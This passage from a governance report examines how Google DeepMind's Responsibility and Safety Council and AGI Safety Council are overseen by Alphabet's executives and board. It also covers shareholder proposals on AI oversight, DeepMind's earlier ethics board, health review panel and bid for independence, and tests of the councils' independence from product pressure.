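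Google wrote in its February 2025 progress report that the "executive reviewers" who make launch decisions also oversee its frameworks, policies and processes. Reviewers who apply the rules learn where those rules fail, but they are also well placed to change rules they find inconvenient.

Google's launch rules cover applications separately from models. An application for children may need parental supervision, for example, and one that generates audio or video must include a way to identify its output, such as the SynthID watermark. A product could therefore fail these requirements even if the RSC has recommended the model it uses. Google has not said whether executives may approve a product built on a model that the RSC has advised against.

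### The councils at Google level

Most of the evidence about oversight above Google DeepMind points to Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer of both Google and Alphabet. According to *Kent Walker*, a biography from the technology trade association TechNet, he oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then became chair of its Advanced Technology Review Council. A biography with the same title from GASA, an organisation that fights online scams, has almost the same sentence, but with the AI Responsibility Council as the body he chairs.

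This looks like one council that changed its name. TechNet credits Walker with nearly 30 years of experience and GASA with over 30, so AI Responsibility Council is probably the later name. It may also be the Responsible AI Council that Google DeepMind described to the British government in October 2023. Somebody may have confused the similar names, or they may belong to two separate groups.

The Trust & Compliance Council, which version 2.0 of the framework listed as a possible approver of response plans, still existed in April 2026, with Walker as one of its chairs, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet also mentions a risk council that oversees data governance and product launches at Google Cloud. The table lists all these bodies.

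| Body | When documented | Known leader or members | Published task | Documented link to the laboratory's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced Technology Review Council** | Undated biography | Kent Walker, chair | Not stated there | None |
| **AI Responsibility Council** | Undated, probably later biography | Kent Walker, chair | Not stated there | None |
| **Responsible AI Council** | October 2023 | Senior executives, not named | Assesses novel and high-risk issues in models | None |
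| **Trust & Compliance Council** | February 2025 and April 2026 | Kent Walker, co-chair | Possible approval of response plans under version 2.0 | Named beside them in version 2.0 |
| **Google Cloud's risk council** | April 2026 | Not published | Oversees Google Cloud's data governance and product launches | None |

None of these documents describes an appeal from the laboratory's councils to a Google council. Version 2.0 is some evidence against one, at least for response plans, because it let either the RSC or the Trust & Compliance Council approve a plan. A council that heard appeals from the RSC would not normally be able to approve plans in its place. In practice, though, a laboratory committee would find it hard to contradict a council co-chaired by one of Alphabet's most senior executives.

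Walker's responsibility for AI has also grown, or at least become more explicit. The two older biographies do not list responsible AI among the teams he oversees, but Alphabet's April 2026 document does. Google's plan to move responsibility staff from the laboratory into global affairs, which Walker runs, would add to that responsibility. If King moved with them, any dispute she took to the Trust & Compliance Council would go to her own boss.

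That could help her by giving her easier access to someone who can stop a launch in another division. But Walker is also responsible for Google's legal defence and government relations. These duties give him good reasons to take safety seriously, since an accident would bring lawsuits and new regulation. However, he may be less concerned about a danger that creates no legal liability, or more concerned about how a written warning would look if it became public.

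### How a warning could reach the directors

Alphabet's board appoints and can dismiss the company's five executive officers: Pichai, Walker, the chief financial officer, the chief investment officer and Google's chief business officer. None comes from Google DeepMind, so a warning from either council would most likely reach the directors through Pichai or Walker. Walker has a documented channel, because the board's Risk and Compliance Committee holds private sessions with senior managers, including the chief legal officer "as appropriate".

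Every year, management also prepares a risk assessment of the whole company to show the board which risks are critical and how management is handling them. The RSC's findings could feed into this assessment, but it is hard to judge how far Google has connected the two. In October 2023, Google DeepMind wrote that Google "is integrating" the evaluation of new models into its existing system for managing company risks. In April 2026, Alphabet still described the integration of AI reviews into that system as under way. This work may never be finished, since the models keep changing. Even when the integration works well, a council's detailed objection may reach the directors as one line in a long list that also includes competition lawsuits and power cuts.

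The charter of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee offers a more direct route on paper. It allows managers "with authority over Risks and compliance oversight" to speak to the committee personally at any time. Legg or King might qualify, though the charter doesn't define the phrase. The committee can also inspect any company record, ask any employee to attend a meeting, and hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. It could therefore read the RSC's minutes if it knew they contained something worth reading. No public document shows that it has ever asked for them.

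Directors may also take part in oversight below board level. In its 2026 answer to a shareholder proposal on misinformation, Alphabet wrote that internal committees overseeing AI risk "include members of Google's senior management and our Board". If this means that directors sit on those committees, it could refer only to Pichai, who is both a manager and a director. An independent director's attendance would be more significant, but Alphabet did not name the committees or the directors.

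### What the board's committees must oversee

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee handled most of this oversight. According to a shareholder resolution published by ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, the committee was responsible for Alphabet's "major risk exposures", which its charter listed as including data privacy and security, competition, civil and human rights, and reputation. The list did not mention AI.

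On 22 October 2025 the board divided this work between two committees. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* still refers to major risk exposures in general, but its specific duties concern finance, operations and infrastructure. The new Risk and Compliance Committee oversees the principal "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". Neither charter mentions AI, and civil and human rights are no longer listed.

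After the division, both committees have the same three members, all independent directors: Roger Ferguson, an economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, who chairs both; Marty Chávez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs with a degree in computer science; and Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. They are well qualified to ask whether a company follows its own procedures. The board's chair, the computer scientist John Hennessy, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel-winning chemist who uses AI to design enzymes, might be better at judging a claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon. Hennessy and Arnold sit on the governance committee, but any director may attend another committee's meetings.

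The Risk and Compliance Committee must meet at least four times a year. It was only two months old at the end of 2025 and had met once. Under its charter, management reports to the committee "as necessary or appropriate", with no fixed interval for reports on AI or any other subject. The 2026 proxy statement describes the updates as "regular".

Alphabet probably had several reasons for creating the committee. In a letter to shareholders, Hennessy linked the change to new regulatory and operational risks and to generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* discusses the committee alongside the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit, which it interprets as a sign that investors want to restrain an aggressive competitive culture. The second explanation would make AI safety at most a secondary purpose, which is consistent with the charter not mentioning it.

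Alphabet says its whole board oversees AI. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that directors received regular reports on AI strategy from the old committee and senior management. In 2026 the board wrote that it discusses AI "regularly and extensively" at full meetings, of which it had held eight in the previous year. To support this, it cited Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, which the board adopted as a flexible framework and "not as a set of binding legal obligations".

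The new charter leaves it unclear when the Risk and Compliance Committee is responsible for AI. The committee "shall not be responsible" for risks that the board or another committee oversees directly, so if the full board directly oversees AI, the committee could reasonably conclude that AI is not its job. The board seems to intend something more flexible, since it also wrote that the committee assists with risks "including those related to AI, as needed", but somebody still has to decide when that help is needed. A breach of California's law on safety frameworks would clearly belong with the committee. A disagreement between Legg and Kavukcuoglu about whether a model might escape human control could be an operational risk for the committee, a strategic question for the full board, or a matter that management never takes to either.

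The unnamed governance bodies that review compliance with the framework every year could include a board committee, but they could equally be internal councils. A board committee would be a sensible choice, because independent directors have less reason than managers to overlook a broken rule. The parts of the 2026 proxy statement on the board's oversight of risk and its response to proposals on AI do not mention the RSC, the AGI Safety Council (ASC) or the framework's annual review.

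### The campaign to put AI in a charter

Shareholders have asked for clearer oversight several times. In 2023 some proposed a review of the Audit and Compliance Committee. According to Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), they wanted the review to consider training for directors, better access to experts, a separate committee for some risks, and a way for employees to report problems to the board anonymously. Anonymous reporting could have been especially useful to a council member whom executives had overruled. The proposal received 8.40% of the votes.

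The following year's proposal dealt specifically with AI. It argued that the committee's charter should name AI because it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024). The proponents also pointed out that many shareholders own a little of almost every company. If Alphabet earned more by releasing a harmful product, these investors could still lose money through the damage to their other holdings. Alphabet did not add AI to the charter.

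A Canadian investor group, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), tried again in 2026 on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. In proposal 12 on the ballot, SHARE asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI and of AI risks to human rights. It argued that the October 2025 changes had left an accountability gap while Alphabet was investing heavily in AI. It also said that Microsoft, Cisco and others had already assigned AI to a board committee, and cited recent legal cases, including a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent.

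Alphabet replied that the proposal was unnecessary. It argued that the whole board should oversee AI because AI affects so many parts of the business, and that broad charters let the committees adapt as new risks appear. It also said that its directors had exceptional technical expertise. ICCR (2026) responded that Alphabet had now clarified, for the first time since the restructuring, who oversaw AI development and deployment.

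Alphabet is right that AI doesn't fit neatly into one committee. Spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and releasing a model with dangerous abilities are both decisions about AI, but they need different expertise. If three directors were given the whole subject, the other seven could also stop thinking about it.

However, the full board is a less independent overseer than the Audit Committee would be. Three of the board's ten members are Pichai and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, while the committee has only independent members. If Pichai overruled a safety council, it would be better for the people reviewing his decision to meet without him. The independent directors do hold private sessions at every regular board meeting, which partly meets this concern, but nobody has to put AI on the agenda. A line in a charter would at least require somebody to ask for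 a report.

Even if Proposal 12 had passed, it might have done little for AGI safety, the ASC's subject, because it focused on human rights and most of its examples were ordinary legal and commercial risks. But it also included a request that the committee discuss how Alphabet implements its policies on developing and deploying AI, and those policies would naturally include the Frontier Safety Framework.

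### What the vote shares mean

Alphabet's shareholders rejected the proposal on 5 June 2026, with 3.73% in favour. That figure is a poor measure of what outside investors thought, because Alphabet's three classes of shares carry different numbers of votes. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet awards Class C shares to employees, so a safety researcher at Google DeepMind can't vote with stock received as pay.

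In April 2026 there were about 5.82 billion Class A votes and 8.36 billion Class B votes. Page controlled 27.4% of the total and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together, although their Class B shares make up only about 6% of Alphabet's shares. A proposal needs a majority of the voting power represented at the meeting, so the two founders can defeat one even if every other shareholder supports it.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from securities filings, estimates how votes outside Class B were cast. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on Proposal 12, counting abstentions. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against it, other shareholders cast 4.01 billion, and the 461 million votes in favour were 11.5% of that, about three times the reported share. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

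| Proposal in June 2026 | Share of all votes | Estimated share without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |

This method gives the highest possible estimate of outside support, although it is described in the analysis as conservative. Any Class B holders who abstained are counted in the same total. If some did not vote, more of the votes against the proposal came from ordinary shareholders, and if any voted in favour, fewer of the supporters were outsiders. If only Page and Brin voted their Class B shares, support among the remaining voters would be about 9.4%.

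Founder control did not decide the result of Proposal 12, because most outside votes were also against it. Founder control did make a great difference to the proposal for equal voting, which nearly all outside votes supported. That proposal received 31.10% of the total vote, and the most any proposal could have received without Class B votes was about 32%.

Outside investors may have opposed Proposal 12 because they thought the existing arrangements were adequate, or because they disliked telling a board how to organise its committees. The second explanation fits the greater support for the two proposals that asked for information. Investors also seemed satisfied with Ferguson, who chairs both risk committees, since he received an estimated 95.4% of the vote excluding Class B shares. Some of the opposition may have been less deliberate, because Alphabet counts a signed proxy form that gives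 no instruction on a shareholder proposal as a vote against it.

Multiplying the 2023 result by three suggests that roughly a quarter of outside votes supported that year's proposal, though turnout and the number of shares were different then. Support for stronger oversight seems to have fallen as AI became more important to the company. But investors may not have changed their minds, because the 2023 proposal asked for a review of many kinds of risk and the 2026 one asked for a specific change to a charter.

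The analysis also credits Proposal 12 with influencing Alphabet before the vote, because the company created the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited the committee in its reply. This is unlikely, because the proposal criticised the October changes and its final text must therefore have been written after them. Earlier proposals could have had some influence, particularly the 2023 one, which suggested a separate committee.

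The founders' votes matter to the councils mainly because they determine who sits on the board. Shareholders elect every director annually and can remove them without cause, so Page and Brin together can replace any director, including the independent ones. Alphabet argues that this structure protects it from short-term pressure and lets it take large, long-term risks. The protection could help a safety council if the founders wanted to delay a profitable model, because other shareholders could not outvote them. The founders would be equally protected if they wanted to release the model against the council's advice.

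Neither founder has a majority alone, so outside investors could matter if the two disagreed. If Brin had supported equal voting in June 2026 and everyone else had voted as they did, the proposal would have received about 60%. The same change would have raised Proposal 12 only to about 33%. It needed support from both founders, or from one founder and many of the investors who voted against it, to pass. Even if it had passed, the board could have left the charter unchanged, because the proposal was only a request.

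## Earlier attempts to give DeepMind independent oversight

DeepMind's founders wanted some protection from Google when it was about to buy their company, long before shareholders asked for AI oversight in a board committee's charter. In 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board. They later recruited outside reviewers for DeepMind's health business and spent years asking for a separate legal structure. Google also briefly had an external advisory council for all its AI work. None of these arrangements is known to be operating today.

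### The 2014 ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI technology. The companies did not confirm this when they announced the sale. The Guardian reported three years later that the public had learned of the board from a leak to a technology news site.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the newspaper that Google's offer had not been the best financially. He believed DeepMind had accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board to oversee its work, though he had not known the details of the negotiations. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had convened the board. He called it "an internal board" and said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside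 AI, who needed time to learn the field. DeepMind still refused to say who the members were or what they discussed.

A board can be both internal and neutral if its members are free to disagree with the company, but outsiders can't judge whether they are free without knowing who they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence about who was on the board, arguing that a board concerned with long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. He could think of no other small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company acquired it.

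*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the best account of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it came to exist. Another source said that all three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

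If that account is right, the board had a stronger legal position than any other oversight body DeepMind has had. But the agreement may have had two weaknesses. It applied to AGI, so it may have given the board no say over anything DeepMind was building at the time, and someone would have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. It was also a contract between a parent and what became its wholly owned subsidiary. Unless the founders or some third party could enforce it in court, Google could in principle have appointed managers at DeepMind who would agree to change it. The text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the barristers who drafted it dealt with this.

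Neither company appears to have announced the board's end. Legg now leads the AGI Safety Council (ASC), which covers a similar subject, but no public document links it to the old board.

### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind was much more open about its health business. When it launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the nine-member panel, which included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman, who led the health work, wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us".

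The unit's first product, an app called Streams, alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. It did not yet use AI, but it used identifiable patient records, and many people disliked the idea of a Google-owned company holding them.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its terms in its first report. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year, which it could spend on any expert without approval. The panel had its own secretariat and set its own agenda. Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

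The reviewers used this freedom to hire a security firm to inspect the app, its code and the data centre, and they published the results, including a handful of minor flaws. They also commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that had supplied the records. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. Huppert wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his later account of the experiment, that the panel would have published the opinion whatever its conclusion. Britain's data protection regulator later took a view of DeepMind's role similar to the lawyer's, but found that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

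In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could "insulate itself against Alphabet" if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do. It also asked how much a new chief executive could change. Many of the unit's commitments went further than the law required, so courts would not necessarily enforce them. The panel recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its promises dependable even if its leaders left or Alphabet intervened.

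Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that DeepMind Health would move to Google, and the panel came to an end, as Research Professional News reported. Hodson found that partner hospitals had received three days' notice. He also wrote that the company seemed to have broken Suleyman's 2016 promise that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind disagreed, saying that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that turning Streams into a Google service did not allow Google to use the data in its other products. It described the merger as a way to bring similar work together with more resources.

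DeepMind's explanation may be entirely accurate, but the panel still identified the right risk and published its warning in time for someone to act, which was all it had the power to do.

One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had already objected to that lack of power. Several people told Hodson that he resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. They said he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the reviewers' freedom to speak made their panel "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected. The members started as volunteers, but DeepMind later agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, which Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data for AI* identifies as the rate for non-executive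 directors in the National Health Service.

The company also kept some influence over the panel. Under rules agreed by 2018, DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision on new reviewers, and the panel had to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. The notice period gave DeepMind a fair chance to reply. Control over appointments limited the panel's independence more seriously, because a company can use it to replace difficult reviewers with more agreeable ones.

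Outside opinion was mostly favourable. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the panel's access, budget and freedom from secrecy rules, and urged other companies to copy it. Huppert called the results "a mixed bag". He thought the panel had improved how DeepMind Health worked but had not lasted long enough to earn the public's trust. Neither group that took over the health work used an equivalent panel.

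### The attempt to win a separate legal structure

DeepMind's managers meanwhile spent years seeking an independent legal structure for the whole laboratory because of the sensitivity of its research. In late April 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the negotiations, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the managers' ideas included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups.

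DeepMind was already a separate legal entity within Alphabet, so the managers must have wanted something that its owner would find harder to direct. A non-profit could have provided this because its directors have to serve its stated purpose, whereas the directors of an ordinary subsidiary can usually treat the parent company's commercial interests as their own. If Google had asked a non-profit DeepMind for a model that its directors considered dangerous, they would have had a legal reason to refuse.

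The request also suggests that the founders thought the 2014 agreement was not enough. They may have doubted that they could enforce it, or wanted protection for work that fell short of AGI. Perhaps they wanted more freedom to run their own research, as managers of subsidiaries often do for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Google had a financial reason to refuse. Hodson reported that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and most owners would hesitate to keep covering such losses while giving up control of the results. DeepMind's dependence on Google's money and computers would also have weakened any new structure. Even directors with the legal right to refuse Google's requests might have been reluctant to do so while Google was paying for the research.

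Singh wrote that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. This was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council, which Kent Walker chaired at some point. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article from The Verge, names that council as the body taking over.

DeepMind's autonomy is still disputed. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between the laboratory and Google was breaking down after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy, though any autonomy it has depends on Google's permission. Hassabis, who once negotiated for distance from the parent company, was also becoming Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO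 Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Google's external advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019) announced an outside council to advise Google on its own AI work, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. It was meant to complement the internal reviews that applied Google's AI Principles. Under the plan, the council had no vote on products. Its eight members included economists, philosophers and policymakers, and they were to meet four times a year and write reports giving feedback on the company's projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*.

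Two appointments caused most of the controversy. Google employees petitioned for the removal of Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on immigrants and on gay and transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against Google's work on military drone imaging. A third appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat within days.

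Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment", while critics blamed the company's choice of members. Both can be true, since a company that wants a politically varied council has to expect objections to some members, and Google seems to have been unprepared for those objections. It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

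The protest was possible because the names had been published. Outsiders didn't know who sat on the 2014 ethics board, so nobody petitioned against its members. Google may have drawn the unhelpful lesson that keeping members' names secret avoids protests.

### Comparison with today's councils

The table compares the four arrangements with the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the ASC.

| Arrangement | Outside members | Legal standing | Publication |
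|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics board (2014)** | DeepMind said it was bringing in outside experts; names not published | A contract with Google, according to Hodson's source | None known |
| **DeepMind Health reviewers (2016–2018)** | All of them, named | A pledge with DeepMind; no directors' powers | Two annual reports, with commissioned studies |
| **Separate legal structure (talks ended 2021)** | Never set up | Would have been independent in law | Never set up |
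| **External advisory council (2019)** | All eight, named | Advisory; Google could dissolve it | Reports planned; it never met |
| **RSC and ASC (current)** | None known | Internal bodies; no independent standing known | No reports known under their own names |

Today's councils offer less outside membership and less publication than DeepMind Health's panel did. The outside experts Google consults are not known to sit on either council. DeepMind once paid nine outsiders to inspect its work and publish what they found, so it can't easily argue that such an arrangement is impossible.

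Google DeepMind could argue that the arrangement suits hospital software better than frontier models. Publishing a flaw in Streams was mainly embarrassing, while publishing details of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Huppert also found that the reviewers' complete freedom to speak limited what they could learn, because DeepMind could not tell them about some matters at the Alphabet level unless they signed confidentiality agreements, which they had not done. A panel reviewing unreleased models would constantly have this problem. Its members could agree to keep technical details secret but reserve the right to publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

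This history is weaker evidence about whether outsiders would make Google DeepMind's models safer. The health panel never had to judge whether a system might help with a cyberattack or escape human control, the 2019 council made no decisions, and the ethics board was responsible for a technology that did not yet exist. An internal council of senior executives who direct their own staff may well prevent more harm than a panel of prominent outsiders that meets four times a year.

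It is also unclear whether these arrangements failed because they were independent. The health panel ended in a reorganisation, the advisory council in a dispute over its members, and the talks when Google refused to continue them. The RSC's reviews have outlasted all three, perhaps because executives find them useful, or because they have never burdened the company enough for anyone to want to end them.

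The earlier attempts are most relevant to the current councils on the question of legal standing. Google ended the health panel's work by moving a business unit, and it ended the advisory council by adding a note to a blog post. Nothing that has been made public would prevent Google from closing the RSC or the ASC just as easily.

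## Whether the councils are independent of product pressure

Google never gave DeepMind the separate legal structure its managers wanted, so the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council (ASC) can't be legally independent of Google. They could still be independent in a more limited sense, but only if the managers who want a launch couldn't ignore or replace council members who oppose it. Public evidence is enough to judge only a few of the conditions for this, and most of those count against the councils' independence.

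### Google DeepMind's commercial role

DeepMind was once mainly a research laboratory, and other parts of Google turned its work into products. That changed after the 2023 merger. In October 2024, Sundar Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app from Google's search and advertising unit into the laboratory. The Information described this as fixing a mistake, because Demis Hassabis had overseen AI research but not how Google released AI products. The move probably made Google quicker, but it also made the same managers responsible for a model's safety and for the success of the app that uses it.

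Competition put these managers under heavy pressure in 2026. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that the laboratory had to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Anthropic had just previewed its Claude Mythos model. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google promised in May to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race".

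By August the model was months late, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new ones, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory that month. Axios reported that he said his primary focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap and that staff had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He also said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, and several engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its separation from Google, which Google disputed.

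If a safety reviewer had wanted another month of tests on Gemini 3.5 Pro in July, everyone at the meeting would have known that the model was late and that colleagues were exhausted. The reviewer would have needed unusually good evidence to ask for a third missed date, even if nobody had ordered them to keep quiet. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities, so the delays are not evidence that a council held the model back.

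The councils' known leaders are all executives of the company under this pressure. Helen King, co-chair of the RSC, also led the ninety-person responsibility team that Google planned to move into global affairs in September 2026, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news item relaying a Quartz report. King therefore probably now works in the part of Google that handles lobbying.

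The move could make King's team more independent of product managers, because the head of the laboratory would no longer control its budget or its members' careers. But staff told managers that the team would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. King replied that the team would keep its work, its staff numbers and its access to the laboratory and computing power, and that Google would continue to support publication of its research. If King is right, the main remaining worry is that global affairs staff have their own reasons to dislike bad news, because they have to defend Google to governments.

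Tom Lue, formerly the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, similarly oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's profile *Tom Lue*. A governance specialist who thinks a safety claim is too optimistic may therefore share a boss with the people who want to repeat it to a regulator.

### Seven tests of independence

Companies in other industries have long had to supervise people who profit from taking risks. Many use the three lines model, which divides this work among three groups. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists advise those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether the arrangement works and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied this model to AI companies.

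The governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that these companies also need internal auditors, partly because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing. He acknowledged that auditors slow things down, can be captured by senior managers, and are useful only if they are good at spotting bad practice. The RSC mostly resembles the risk specialists in this framework, since it examines other people's projects and advises on them. Neither council resembles an internal audit department. Alphabet's auditors could examine the councils, but no public document shows that they have.

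The seven tests in the table follow from this approach. "Not met" means that the public evidence suggests that the condition doesn't hold, and "unknown" means that the evidence is inconclusive.

| Test | What would meet it | RSC | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment and removal** | Product managers can't choose or dismiss the members | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Reporting line** | The council reports regularly to independent directors | Unknown | Unknown |
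| **Outside members** | Some members don't work for Google | Not met, as of October 2023 | Unknown |
| **Access to evidence** | Members see test results the developers can't filter | Met, by the company's account | Unknown |
| **Power to stop a release** | A refusal holds unless independent directors reverse it | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Protection of dissent** | Members can object, and go over a manager's head, without harm to their careers | Unknown | Unknown |
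| **Publication** | The council reports on its own work | Not met | Not met |

Ten of the fourteen results are unknown. These should not count as failures, because Google may have good internal rules that it has never published. But the councils can't reassure outsiders on these points until Google publishes the rules, and several would be harmless to reveal. For example, disclosing who appoints the RSC's members would not help an attacker or a competitor.

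The only pass is for the RSC's access to evidence, because people outside the development team run the assurance evaluations. The pass is qualified because developers help write the council's other main source, the Ethics and Safety Assessment. The ASC probably sees much of the same material, but the company hasn't described what it receives.

The reporting line is hard to judge. King and Shane Legg, who leads the ASC, may have the right to speak directly to a committee of Alphabet's board, but an executive who used it against Pichai's wishes would take a considerable personal risk. A fixed yearly meeting between each council and the independent directors would remove most of the conflict, because nobody would have to accuse a superior of anything to get a meeting.

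How members are appointed may matter more than any of the other conditions. A council with a formal veto is weak if the head of the laboratory can replace its members with people who will never use the veto. An advisory council could be strong if its members held secure posts and the company had to explain in writing why it rejected their advice.

### Arguments for and against insiders

Insiders know things that an outside expert would take months to learn. Suppose a team promises to add a filter before launch. An outside reviewer might check whether the design is sound, but a senior manager would know that the only two engineers who could build it had just moved to another project. Insiders can also act early and order changes, such as adding testers for a model, that an outside panel could only recommend.

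These advantages are good reasons to include insiders on a council, but not to exclude everyone else. Outsiders can ask insiders for facts, and they may question assumptions that everyone in the company has stopped noticing. Barrett and colleagues reported that six external reviewers found a weak premise in one of Google DeepMind's published safety cases. Early influence also leaves little evidence, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a lack of objections.

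The main argument against insiders is that they share the developers' incentives. Even people who care about safety can be too ready to believe that a safeguard works when the alternative is to disappoint colleagues they have known for years. That could include Legg, who clearly did not take up AI safety to please Google, since he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong.

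The RSC's rotating membership of senior leaders may add to this. A leader who judges someone else's project in March may have to submit one in June, perhaps to some of the same people, which gives each of them a reason to be lenient. Nobody has reported that RSC members exchange favours this way, but universities and research funders have rules against similar conflicts because people can easily do so without mentioning it.

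Executives have plenty to lose from a disaster, including their reputations and the value of their shares, which probably makes them careful about accidents that people could quickly trace to Google. This incentive is weaker against a small chance of a very large harm, because the benefit of an earlier launch arrives within weeks, while the harm may never happen, or may happen after the executive has left. In addition, most victims of a serious cyberattack would not be Google shareholders.

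Governments and independent specialists test some Gemini models, and Alphabet's independent directors can ask questions. But Google mostly decides which outsiders see a model and when. The Frontier Risk article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company may involve external parties "as needed" but has not committed to what they will do or what information they will get.

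A council of mostly insiders with two or three outside members would keep nearly all the advantages of the present arrangement. The outsiders could sign confidentiality agreements and still have the right to take an objection to the independent directors. Adding them would do little about another source of pressure, the standard the reviewers apply. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework allows reviewers to consider what rival companies already offer, so even a completely independent council could find it easier to approve a Google model after a competitor released a poorly protected one. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one will tend to set the standard for the rest.

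### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in late March 2025. In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on major new models more powerful than any then available. It made similar promises to the G7 governments and at a summit in Seoul. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson said that the company had completed its assurance evaluations before the release and that the documents were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

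*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that when the model card came out, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow with the final version. Google was still calling the model a preview, although it was offering it widely to American college students.

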